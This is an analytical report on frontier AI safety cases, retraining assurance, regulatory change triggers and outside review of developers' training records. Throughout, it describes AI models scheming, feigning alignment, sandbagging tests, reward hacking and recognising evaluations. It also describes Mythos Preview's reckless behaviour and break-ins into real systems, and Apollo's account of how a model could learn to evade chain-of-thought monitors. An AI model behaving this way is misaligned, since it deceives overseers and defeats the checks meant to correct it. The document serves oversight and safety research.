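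Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature were too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many minor defeaters, answers them all and leaves out the serious ones. A card can't prevent this, but it helps if someone outside the team proposes some of the defeaters and the team keeps rejected ones along with the reasons for rejecting them. Language models can also suggest defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about judging such suggestions automatically. The evidence for the cards is limited to two case studies, and no trial has tested whether reviewers find more problems by using them.

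### Criticism of frontier safety cases

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an adequate understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

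*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case for its clear structure and open tests, but finds missing side warrants, undefined terms and unresolved defeaters. The most serious objection concerns the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. The case supports this premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to human employees behind this claim, with no worked examples or formal analysis. They also give two counterexamples in which severe harm required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

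These accidents undermine the premise, although they don't show that Gemini could cause severe harm. Better tests of stealth would not fix the premise. The same applies to training evidence, because a developer can measure KL divergence precisely and still have no good reason to think that it tracks the behaviour in the claim.

Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases built mainly on release tests could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision. Their GSN example addresses two hazards, a model that feigns good behaviour and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction. For each, it gives separate arguments about development, deployment and the period afterwards. Its evidence comes from published research, so it demonstrates a structure and doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate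 on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should bring together evidence about risks throughout development. That is a good answer only if the team writes the case during training instead of starting it the week before release.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a well-written safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, because teams work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding by explaining the argument, reasoning with it, making predictions, challenging it and revising it. For example, a reviewer could ask the manager approving the assistant what would happen to the 0.1% limit if the 3,000 requests came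 from only 60 templates. A manager who knows that the limit could rise to about 5% understands how much it depends on the requests being independent.

Under their method, developers also list the simplifications in an argument, such as assuming that trials are independent or that a detector is perfect, and show that each is true enough for the decision. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to a book's argument about AI catastrophe. They designed tests of understanding but have not yet tried them, so it is unknown whether the tests distinguish real understanding from rehearsed answers.

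### Anthropic's argument from its training process

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview contains a real argument from training evidence to a conclusion about safety, though in ordinary prose. The risk in question is that the model might act harmfully by itself, for example by sabotaging safety research or planting security holes in code. Anthropic rates the protection that its training process provides against this as "moderately strong". It gives three lines of evidence, roughly in order of importance:

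1. At the model's current level of ability, the most concerning forms of misalignment would leave detectable signs in the training data. Anthropic's monitoring gives a reasonably good view of the worst behaviour, and what it found was not severe enough to produce concerning misalignment through training.
2. The training environments do not reward the kinds of power-seeking that would contribute much to these risks.
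3. Similar training has not tended to produce coherently misaligned models, meaning models that pursue a harmful goal consistently across situations.

The main gap, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it expects post-training data to show signs of only two of the five possible sources of misalignment it lists. In one, training rewards a bad behaviour directly, and in the other it rewards a milder behaviour that develops into something worse. The other three may leave no visible sign. Bad behaviour learned in pretraining can survive later training, unbalanced data can cause proxy misalignment, as it did with the excess refusals, and a deceptive model can deliberately produce harmless-looking data.

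Anthropic's argument that the most concerning forms would be visible therefore depends on these three sources being mild or unlikely. Anthropic expects the first two to cause misbehaviour only in particular contexts, without a consistent strategy or concealment, because it sees no reason to expect otherwise. This is plausible, but the training monitors can't test it.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to deception, which by definition involves strategy and concealment, so the argument needs another premise, that the model can't yet hide its intentions reliably. Anthropic supports this with tests of secret side tasks, in which the model rarely succeeded. However, it acknowledges that the model can probably recognise these tests and that it hasn't ruled out deliberate underperformance. If the model did underperform on purpose, the tests would wrongly suggest that it can't hide its intentions.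 The premise will also become harder to defend as models improve.

Mythos Preview behaved recklessly inside the company, and the training monitors had given only an unclear warning of it. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental misgeneralization, which it would not expect to leave direct evidence in training. The behaviour doesn't contradict Anthropic's main claim, since reckless shortcuts are different from a coherent harmful goal. But it shows that one can't infer from acceptable-looking training data that a model will behave acceptably.

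Anthropic's screening of its environments is a good reason to think that training did not directly reward power-seeking, but it provides little evidence about recklessness in pursuit of an ordinary task, the problem that actually appeared.

Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in ability than previous releases. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, it had also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. Anthropic considers this limited evidence about Mythos Preview, because those models are much less capable.

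The three lines overlap, although Anthropic calls them independent. The good record of earlier models counts as evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them. That depends on the same assumption as the first line, that models at this level can't hide it well. Suppose each line had a 20% chance of being wrong. All three would be wrong 0.8% of the time if they were fully independent, but as much as 20% of the time if one shared mistake could make them all wrong. Nobody knows the real figures, but the overlap makes the combined evidence weaker than three independent lines would be.

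The training evidence supports a fairly confident conclusion that known kinds of reward hacking did not go largely unnoticed, and a weaker one that training did not directly teach severe misbehaviour. "Moderately strong" seems fair for these risks, but it is too generous for misalignment that leaves no sign in the data, where the argument rests mostly on expectations about how such a model would behave. Anthropic bases its overall rating of "very low" risk on audits of the finished model and monitoring of its use as well as on training evidence. Neither audits nor monitoring require misalignment to have been visible during training.

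Later events weakened that additional support. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. In September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. These events show that audits can also miss serious problems, so they are a less dependable backup for what training monitors can't detect. They don't prove that the April rating of Mythos Preview's training was wrong.

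The April update discloses nearly all of these weaknesses, but in separate places, so readers have to work out for themselves how the list of undetectable sources, the account of the reckless behaviour and the limits of the secrecy tests affect the rating. Anthropic could have attached each weakness as a defeater to the claim that the most concerning misalignment would leave detectable signs, and marked it "open" or "partly answered". Readers could then have seen at once how much of the rating depended on the model being unable to deceive.

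## Deciding how much of the case to redo after a change

Retraining gives a model new weights, so any claim about the old model might not hold for the new one. The card-number test, for example, shows only how the previous assistant answered those 3,000 requests. That test is quick to repeat, but other parts of a case, such as an open-ended audit by outside experts or a review of every training environment, take much longer to replace. A company that retrains every few weeks can't repeat all of this each time, so it needs a defensible way to decide which parts still hold.

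### Transfer assurance

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for deciding how much of the assurance case to redo in systems such as self-driving cars and drones. They had also developed AMLAS, and they point out that current practice would mean repeating all of it after any retraining, because even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects. Their method was inspired by transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. Transfer assurance has three stages and would keep parts of the assurance case fixed in the same way.

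The first takes place before deployment. Developers build the model and its case, then search the case's evidence, assumptions, context and justifications for conditions that would undermine the argument if they changed. They set up monitors for these conditions and record why each one matters. In one of the paper's examples, an object classifier has an accuracy of 87% and its system is expected to meet the object once every 10 hours, which means about one mistake every 77 hours. If the system met the object every 2 hours, the same classifier would make a mistake about every 15 hours. A monitor could therefore count how often the classifier reports the object.

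It is harder to monitor whether the model's answers are right, because nobody labels the data during operation. Picardi and colleagues suggest using context. For example, if a car on a British motorway detects a 30 mph sign, it has probably made a mistake.

The second stage begins with a response trigger, which can be an alarm from a monitor or a developer's wish to improve the model. People then work out which parts of the case the change affects and explain their reasoning in a change impact report. They may be able to avoid retraining by restricting where the system operates. If they do retrain, they choose the retraining method and the assurance plan together so that they can keep as much of the case as possible.

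In the third stage, developers retrain the model, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors. If the model has to recognise a new subclass of object, they must justify the new data and labels, but they may not need to re-examine the old data or the frozen layers.

The same process could work for the customer-service assistant. Its case covers only English-language chat, so the company monitors the share of chats in other languages. Suppose Spanish rises from 1% to 6% of chats. The company could pass these chats to staff, which would leave the case intact. If it fine-tunes the assistant on Spanish transcripts instead, the change impact report might include these entries:

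| Part of the case | Effect of the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Request set P | Contains only English requests | Keep it for English and collect a Spanish set |
| No card numbers given out in 3,000 trials | Describes the old weights | Repeat in both languages |
| Detector found all 200 planted card numbers | Covers only English number words | Plant numbers in Spanish replies |
| Checks of the training code | The code is the same, but the data is new | Repeat the token and loss-mask checks, keep the rest |
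| Separate filter on replies | The program is the same, but its input is new | Test it on Spanish replies |

Picardi and colleagues had no strategy yet for the hardest problem, assuring part of an incrementally trained model. They also had no guidance on when to collect more data, relabel it or narrow the scope, and they considered the relevant changes difficult to detect in complex environments. The paper is a proposal with short examples, so it doesn't show how much work the process would save or how often it would leave a false claim in place. Since then, regulators have put related ideas into practice by approving planned updates in advance and letting developers reuse earlier assessments.

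### What could justify keeping a claim

A frozen component gives the same output for the same input, and you can confirm that it hasn't changed by checking a fingerprint of its file. If the first 20 layers of a network are frozen, claims about what those layers compute still hold. If only the last 20 are frozen, they now receive different values from the retrained layers, which earlier tests may not have covered. LoRA freezes all the original weights, but the small additions it trains can change the whole model's behaviour, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

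Retraining a model can also make a separate program less effective, even if that program hasn't changed. Suppose the assistant's filter catches 99% of card numbers written in digits and 60% of those written in words. If retraining raises the share of card numbers the assistant writes in words from 2% to 30%, the share the filter misses rises from 1.8% to 12.7%.

Unchanged outputs on the relevant inputs are stronger evidence. With sampling switched off, the new assistant might give exactly the same reply as the old one to 2,850 of the 3,000 requests. The old grades still apply to those replies, so only 150 need grading. This saves a lot of work if experts grade the replies, but very little if a script does, since the new assistant still has to answer every request. The live service samples its replies, however, so a rise in the probability of a rare bad reply might not show up in this comparison.

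Comparing fewer requests saves more work but supports a much weaker claim. If the company compares 500 replies and all of them match, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.6% of replies changed. Adding the old limit of 0.0998% on the failure rate gives a new limit of about 0.7%, seven times the rate in the claim, and the confidence in this new limit could again be as low as 90%.

A mathematical bound on the change could preserve a claim without any new grading. The earlier bound on forgetting also applies to a failure rate, which can move by at most $\sqrt{H\bar{D}/2}$ when replies have $H$ tokens and the mean KL is $\bar{D}$ nats per token. Suppose the old test had shown a failure rate of at most 0.05%, leaving room for a rise of 0.05 percentage points. With 100-token replies, the bound would protect the claim only if the mean KL was at most

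$$\bar{D} = \frac{2 \times 0.0005^2}{100} = 5 \times 10^{-9}$$

The company's reference runs differed from each other by about a million times more. A bound like this is therefore unlikely to show that a claim still holds after ordinary fine-tuning.

A small weight change isn't enough to justify keeping a claim, since even an update of 13 numbers can have a large effect. The developer would also have to know how sensitive the outputs are to the changed weights for all the relevant inputs.

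### How rules decide that a change matters

Regulators and developers also need rules for when a change requires a new assessment. These rules can be based on the input to the change (such as compute or time), its declared type or its measured effect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers both the declared type of a change and its measured effect. A manufacturer of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. According to FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely impact. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly.

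The FDA edition of December 2024 explains how to handle each update:

1. If the plan lists the change and the manufacturer followed the plan's methods, the manufacturer documents the update and releases it.
2. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer did not follow those methods, the update probably needs a new application.
3. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules for device changes apply.

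For example, a plan for software that recognises skin cancer might allow retraining on new images from the same type of camera, as long as the software still detects at least 92% of cancers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the exemption applies to devices that needed full premarket approval only if they remain safe and effective.

This approach works well for narrow claims because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before seeing the result, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific, testable changes, and they must keep the device within its intended use. A customer-service company could describe a routine exchange of transcripts in this way, but a developer would struggle to list everything a new reward might change. Experience with these plans is also limited. *Study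 finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers in a study covering 2023 to 2025 were not using them, though FDA's final guidance on AI appeared only in December 2024.

The European Union uses a threshold based only on compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties, not how much of an assurance case to redo. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The threshold doesn't apply to developers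 who modify their own models, because the Commission treats later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

The amount of compute used in a change is a poor guide to whether a safety claim still holds. Paulo and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with only 5,900 examples of bad career advice. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the examples averaged 500 tokens and pretraining used 5 trillion, one pass through them would take less than a millionth of the original compute. The Commission's threshold would be more than 500,000 times higher than the compute for that pass.

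The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer that signs to write a safety framework for its models with systemic risk and justify its own trigger points for lighter evaluations. The suggested triggers include time, training compute, stage of development and user access. Anthropic uses a trigger based on access when it runs 24 hours of alignment testing before making a model available internally.

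Most of these triggers measure inputs, so they can miss small but harmful changes. If a developer ran an evaluation at every doubling of training compute, a run that grew from $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ operations would trigger six evaluations, while fine-tuning that added another 1% of compute would trigger none.

Under the code, measured effects can also lead to a deeper assessment, whether they show up in the lighter evaluations, monitoring after release or serious incidents. CSET notes that the full assessment required before release is also required before a significant update. Developers don't have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and a change impact report would be a sensible place to explain why those parts still are.

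Developers who sign must also review the framework itself at least every 12 months after a model's release. They must review it sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate, for example because they plan a major change to model training that could make the risks unacceptable.

| Rule | What it decides | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Whether an update needs a new application | Declared type of change, then measured performance |
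| Commission's one-third threshold | Whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider | Input (compute) |
| Trigger points in developers' frameworks under the EU code | When to run lighter evaluations | Mostly inputs (time, compute), plus stage of development and access |
| Full assessment under the EU code | When to reassess all systemic risks | Declared events (release, significant update) and measured effects |

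The developer can use inputs and declared types to decide when to test, because both are known before training starts. To decide whether a claim still holds, the developer has to measure the effect of the change, and should measure it against a fixed baseline. Suppose the company accepts any update that lowers the assistant's rate of declining improper requests by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Ten updates could each pass and together lower the rate by 3 points. Comparing every update with the last fully assessed version prevents this. FDA has a similar rule for devices cleared because they resemble an existing one. A manufacturer that applies again for such a device must compare the new version with the one cleared before any changes under the plan.

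### Three common changes

The table below gives a starting point for a developer who changes only one thing. In all three cases, the developer should repeat the direct tests of the main claims on the final checkpoint.

Changing the learning rate affects the smallest part of the case, since the data and the reward stay the same, but it can alter how much the model forgets. A new dataset can affect behaviour unrelated to its subject, so tests limited to that subject aren't enough. Changing the reward usually requires redoing the largest part of the case, because the model may find new ways to exploit the new reward. The change can also make estimates of a monitor's recall outdated, as Google's accidental penalty on its model's reasoning showed.

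| Change | What can usually stand | What to redo | When to redo more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learning rate | Data review, vetting of environments, most code checks | Stability checks, comparison with reference runs, tests of older skills | A result falls outside the noise floor |
| New fine-tuning dataset | Evidence about pretraining, code checks that don't depend on the data | Data review, token and loss-mask checks, behavioural tests inside and outside the dataset's subject | A behaviour changes that the new data doesn't obviously explain |
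| Changed reward | Evidence about pretraining, checks of code that the change doesn't touch | Vetting of environments, checks for reasoning leaking into the reward, estimates of monitor recall, held-out measures, open-ended audits | Reward rises faster than the held-out measure, or monitors find a new kind of hack |

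## Having outsiders check the record

A developer's log can be wrong even if nobody lies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. A search can also skip records. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins into real systems by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

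Most readers can't catch such mistakes because they never see the data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. A developer could also leave out a bad result on purpose. The customer-service company's record mentions a first attempt that crashed, but a reader has only the company's word that no other attempt had a worse result.

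### Training-run assessments

In a 2026 post, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that outsiders routinely carry out training-run assessments, which examine both the model and how the developer produced it in post-training. Apollo divides these assessments by what the outsider gets to see.

| Assessment | What the outsider needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
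| Checkpoint evaluation | Test results from intermediate checkpoints, including the raw chains of thought | Behaviour that appeared during the run, even if it had gone by the end |
| Data inspection | Fine-tuning data, environments, reward models and training episodes | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and where it came from |
| Process review | A log of each intervention in the run and what prompted it | How much the developer did to remove warning signs |

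An outsider can evaluate checkpoints by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run or by querying the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the outsider can follow up on a strange answer.

A data inspection can show whether behaviour seen in a test also happened in training. A checkpoint that pretends to share its developer's aims in a test would be much more worrying if the model had also done this in real training episodes and earned reward for it. The cause matters too, since one bad dataset is easier to fix than a pressure spread across hundreds of environments. The post's author has the impression that developers' staff expect nearly every failure to have a localised cause, and worries that they are under pressure to conclude this. Rosser and Lee could not trace an assistant's broad habits to particular examples, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

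Process reviews matter because repeated repair is a way of optimizing against tests. Apollo thinks a partly redacted log of decisions would be much easier to share than training data. A reviewer could count the repairs, but nobody yet knows how much repair is too much.

### The case for looking before training ends

Apollo's main argument concerns scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Apollo expects a model to be worse at this in the middle of training than at the end. The route it finds most plausible goes as follows:

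1. During reinforcement learning on long tasks, the model learns to pursue goals, including a misaligned one.
2. On some tasks, acting on that goal would lower its reward. The model tries playing along for the sake of the reward, and training reinforces this.
3. Playing along is difficult at first, so the model works through it in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.
4. With practice, the model needs less written reasoning, and penalties for long responses encourage it to leave this part out.
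5. Training also punishes the misbehaviour that people notice, so the model becomes more cautious about when it is safe to misbehave.

Training a model to be helpful and harmless may also change how it phrases its thoughts, which could make its reasoning look more innocent. Staff who find alarming reasoning may add training data with nicer-looking reasoning, which could have the same effect.

Apollo also considers a model that picks up a misaligned persona from its pretraining data. It expects such a model to misbehave visibly in many situations before it learns where it can do so safely, and the experiments on emergent misalignment make this plausible. Apollo thinks scheming is unlikely to arise in pretraining itself, but if it did, Apollo sees no reason to expect anyone could detect it during training without much better interpretability tools.

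If scheming arose, the author thinks there is a somewhat over 50% chance that it would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect in the final model. If these two claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71% for the chance of both to reach 50%, so the author must be fairly confident of both.

The evidence is thin. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models reasoning about graders during training, so at least some of the relevant reasoning is visible. Apollo suggests that such reasoning later disappears. It points out that GPT-5.6 mentioned being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did on one of Apollo's test suites, perhaps because GPT-5.6 recognised the tests without reasoning about them. But these are different models, not checkpoints of one run, and GPT-5.6 may just have suspected tests less often. Nobody has yet observed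 a model becoming a schemer in ordinary training, so the full sequence remains untested.

The argument also assumes that the model would learn to scheme during training rather than work it out later, while in use. It assumes that the model does its difficult reasoning in readable text and that the developer has not trained it to hide that reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed reasoning to reward code, so an assessor would have to check the last assumption for each training run.

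Developers will object that inspectors could leak valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as chains of thought that a competitor could train on, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a detail of the training algorithm. A developer can protect the first kind by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them, but it has to rely mainly on non-disclosure agreements to protect the second. Apollo therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The outsider could also send grading instructions and get back only the scores, though refining the instructions would probably require seeing some raw data.

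The methods are also immature. Outsiders need to study training runs to develop them, but developers have little reason to open their runs to people whose methods are unproven.

Apollo concedes that for many properties testing the final model is enough. If an intermediate checkpoint used slurs and the final model doesn't, the earlier behaviour doesn't matter for safety, because slurs are easy to test for. Training-run assessments are worthwhile only for properties that are hard to verify in the final model and easier to verify during training. Besides scheming, these could include favouring a sponsor, or hiding an ability unless the user gives a password, if a developer secretly trained the model to do so. Someone testing the final model would have to guess the password, but it would appear in the training data.

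Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if they become standard. Still, the first step it proposes seems sensible. Developers could start running outsiders' tests on their own checkpoints now, without sharing training data. The tests can run alongside training, so they wouldn't delay a release.

### What METR has seen

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how far outside checking has gone in practice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample data from alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about training. One was that the model had received no negative reward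 for reasoning about deception or reward hacking. Another was that no earlier checkpoint had deliberately underperformed, and that monitoring would have detected it if one had.

One of these questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots of the model and what Anthropic had done about it, and Anthropic provided evidence. This second question is close to what Apollo means by a process review.

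Other answers were harder to check. METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the responses. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used in training.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but disputed part of Anthropic's argument from training evidence. Anthropic had observed that mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as hacks in its code, and argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide its hacking. METR replied that it wasn't obvious what rates to expect from such a model.

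In early 2026, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR privately that its scan for training environments that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of all the environments scanned, and that people had given the unscanned ones a basic check. This and other details led METR to downgrade its concern from significant to minor. METR mainly disagreed about the alignment tests, because the model might recognise them and they had missed some known misbehaviour. It agreed that the overall risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

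In April, a month after this review, Anthropic disclosed the error that had let reward code see some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. METR had not reported it. An outsider who works from the developer's documents and answers is unlikely to find a fault that the developer hasn't noticed.

METR may also agree with a conclusion that the developer's evidence doesn't support on its own. In its May review of the section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

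Access has widened since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information on how they used and monitored AI. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

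The terms still vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. It was written under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

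More access didn't mean that the public saw more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning themselves.

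### Checking that a run happened as declared

An inspector who searches the training data for a hidden password needs to know that the data is complete and that the developer actually trained the model on it. Several technical methods could help check both.

The simplest is a tamper-evident log. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Each new log entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also covers the previous hash:

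$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the double bar means joining the two pieces of text. If someone alters entry 40, every hash from the 40th onwards changes. The developer could recompute all of them in moments, so an outside party has to receive and date the latest hash regularly. After that, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. The outsider learns practically nothing about the contents, as long as the entries are too long or too random to guess.

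A hash can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the log is complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial remedy called compute accounting. The developer keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check whether the unaccounted chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. This might expose a large secret run, but a second attempt at a 3,000-request test would use far too little computing to stand out.

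An inspector can use saved random seeds to reconstruct the order of the data and work out which examples went into each training step. The seed should be logged before the run, because the developer could otherwise try many seeds and declare the most convenient one.

Because hashes of the checkpoints and data are already on record, the inspector can re-run part of the training. They choose a segment, load its first checkpoint with the optimizer state, train on the declared data and compare the result with the next declared checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the inspector re-runs 50 at random. If the developer falsified 10 segments, the chance of picking at least one is about 40%. If it falsified only one, which might be enough to plant a password, the chance is 5%. The inspector therefore has good reason to also re-run segments that look suspicious, such as those with unusually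 large weight changes.

Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, combines these ideas. The developer saves checkpoints, data order and settings during training, and a verifier re-runs the steps with the largest updates. Its designers hoped that faking a consistent record would take at least as much computing as training the model. Later work found ways to produce records that pass with less computing than training, some of which exploit the verifier's tolerance for small differences. Proof-of-learning was designed to prove who had trained a model, so even a genuine proof wouldn't show that the training was safe.

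Verifiers need that tolerance because the weights of identical runs drift apart. In Chang and colleagues' runs, they differed by about 2% after 100 steps. A small malicious change could easily fit within a 2% tolerance. Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but require more checkpoints. At 700 gigabytes per checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights, saving one every 100 steps of a 100,000-step run would take 700 terabytes, and saving one every step would take 70 petabytes.

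Deterministic software removes the need for a tolerance if the inspector uses the same type of chip and the same software versions. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because a separate program generates the episodes. An inspector could treat the saved episodes as data and re-run only the weight updates, then check separately whether the checkpoint would plausibly have generated those episodes.

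Developers could adopt hashed and time-stamped logs now, since the technology is ordinary. Re-running frontier training is much further off. Scher and Thiergart point out that it needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and in late 2024 they judged that most of the methods they surveyed required years of research and development. They had hostile governments in mind, so checking a cooperative company should be easier. METR's two sabotage reviews relied on documents and what staff told it.

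### Whether it was the right diagnostic

Suppose an inspector re-runs the customer-service company's output comparison and gets the same mean KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Together with a time-stamped log, this result would be strong evidence that the company ran the declared script on the declared checkpoints. It would not be evidence that mean KL can detect an assistant that gives out a card number once in 2,000 requests.

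Scher and Thiergart see the same limit in tests of finished models. Secure hardware could show that only code approved by both sides ran, and that it ran on the right weights. But evaluation science is at such an early stage that many important properties might still be impossible to verify.

For example, a perfect log of Anthropic's power-seeking scan would have shown that the scan ran on 96% of the environments, but not that its instructions should ask more explicitly what each environment's scoring function encourages. An outside reader, METR, recommended that change. METR also suggested that Anthropic have people try to defeat the scan, and use several different language models for it in case one has a blind spot.

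An outsider can test a diagnostic by planting a fault. For the assistant, they could fine-tune a copy on transcripts that disclose a few card numbers, then check whether the output comparison raises an alarm. The fault has to resemble what the diagnostic is meant to catch. In 2025, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because those behaviours didn't closely match the ones the monitors were meant to detect.
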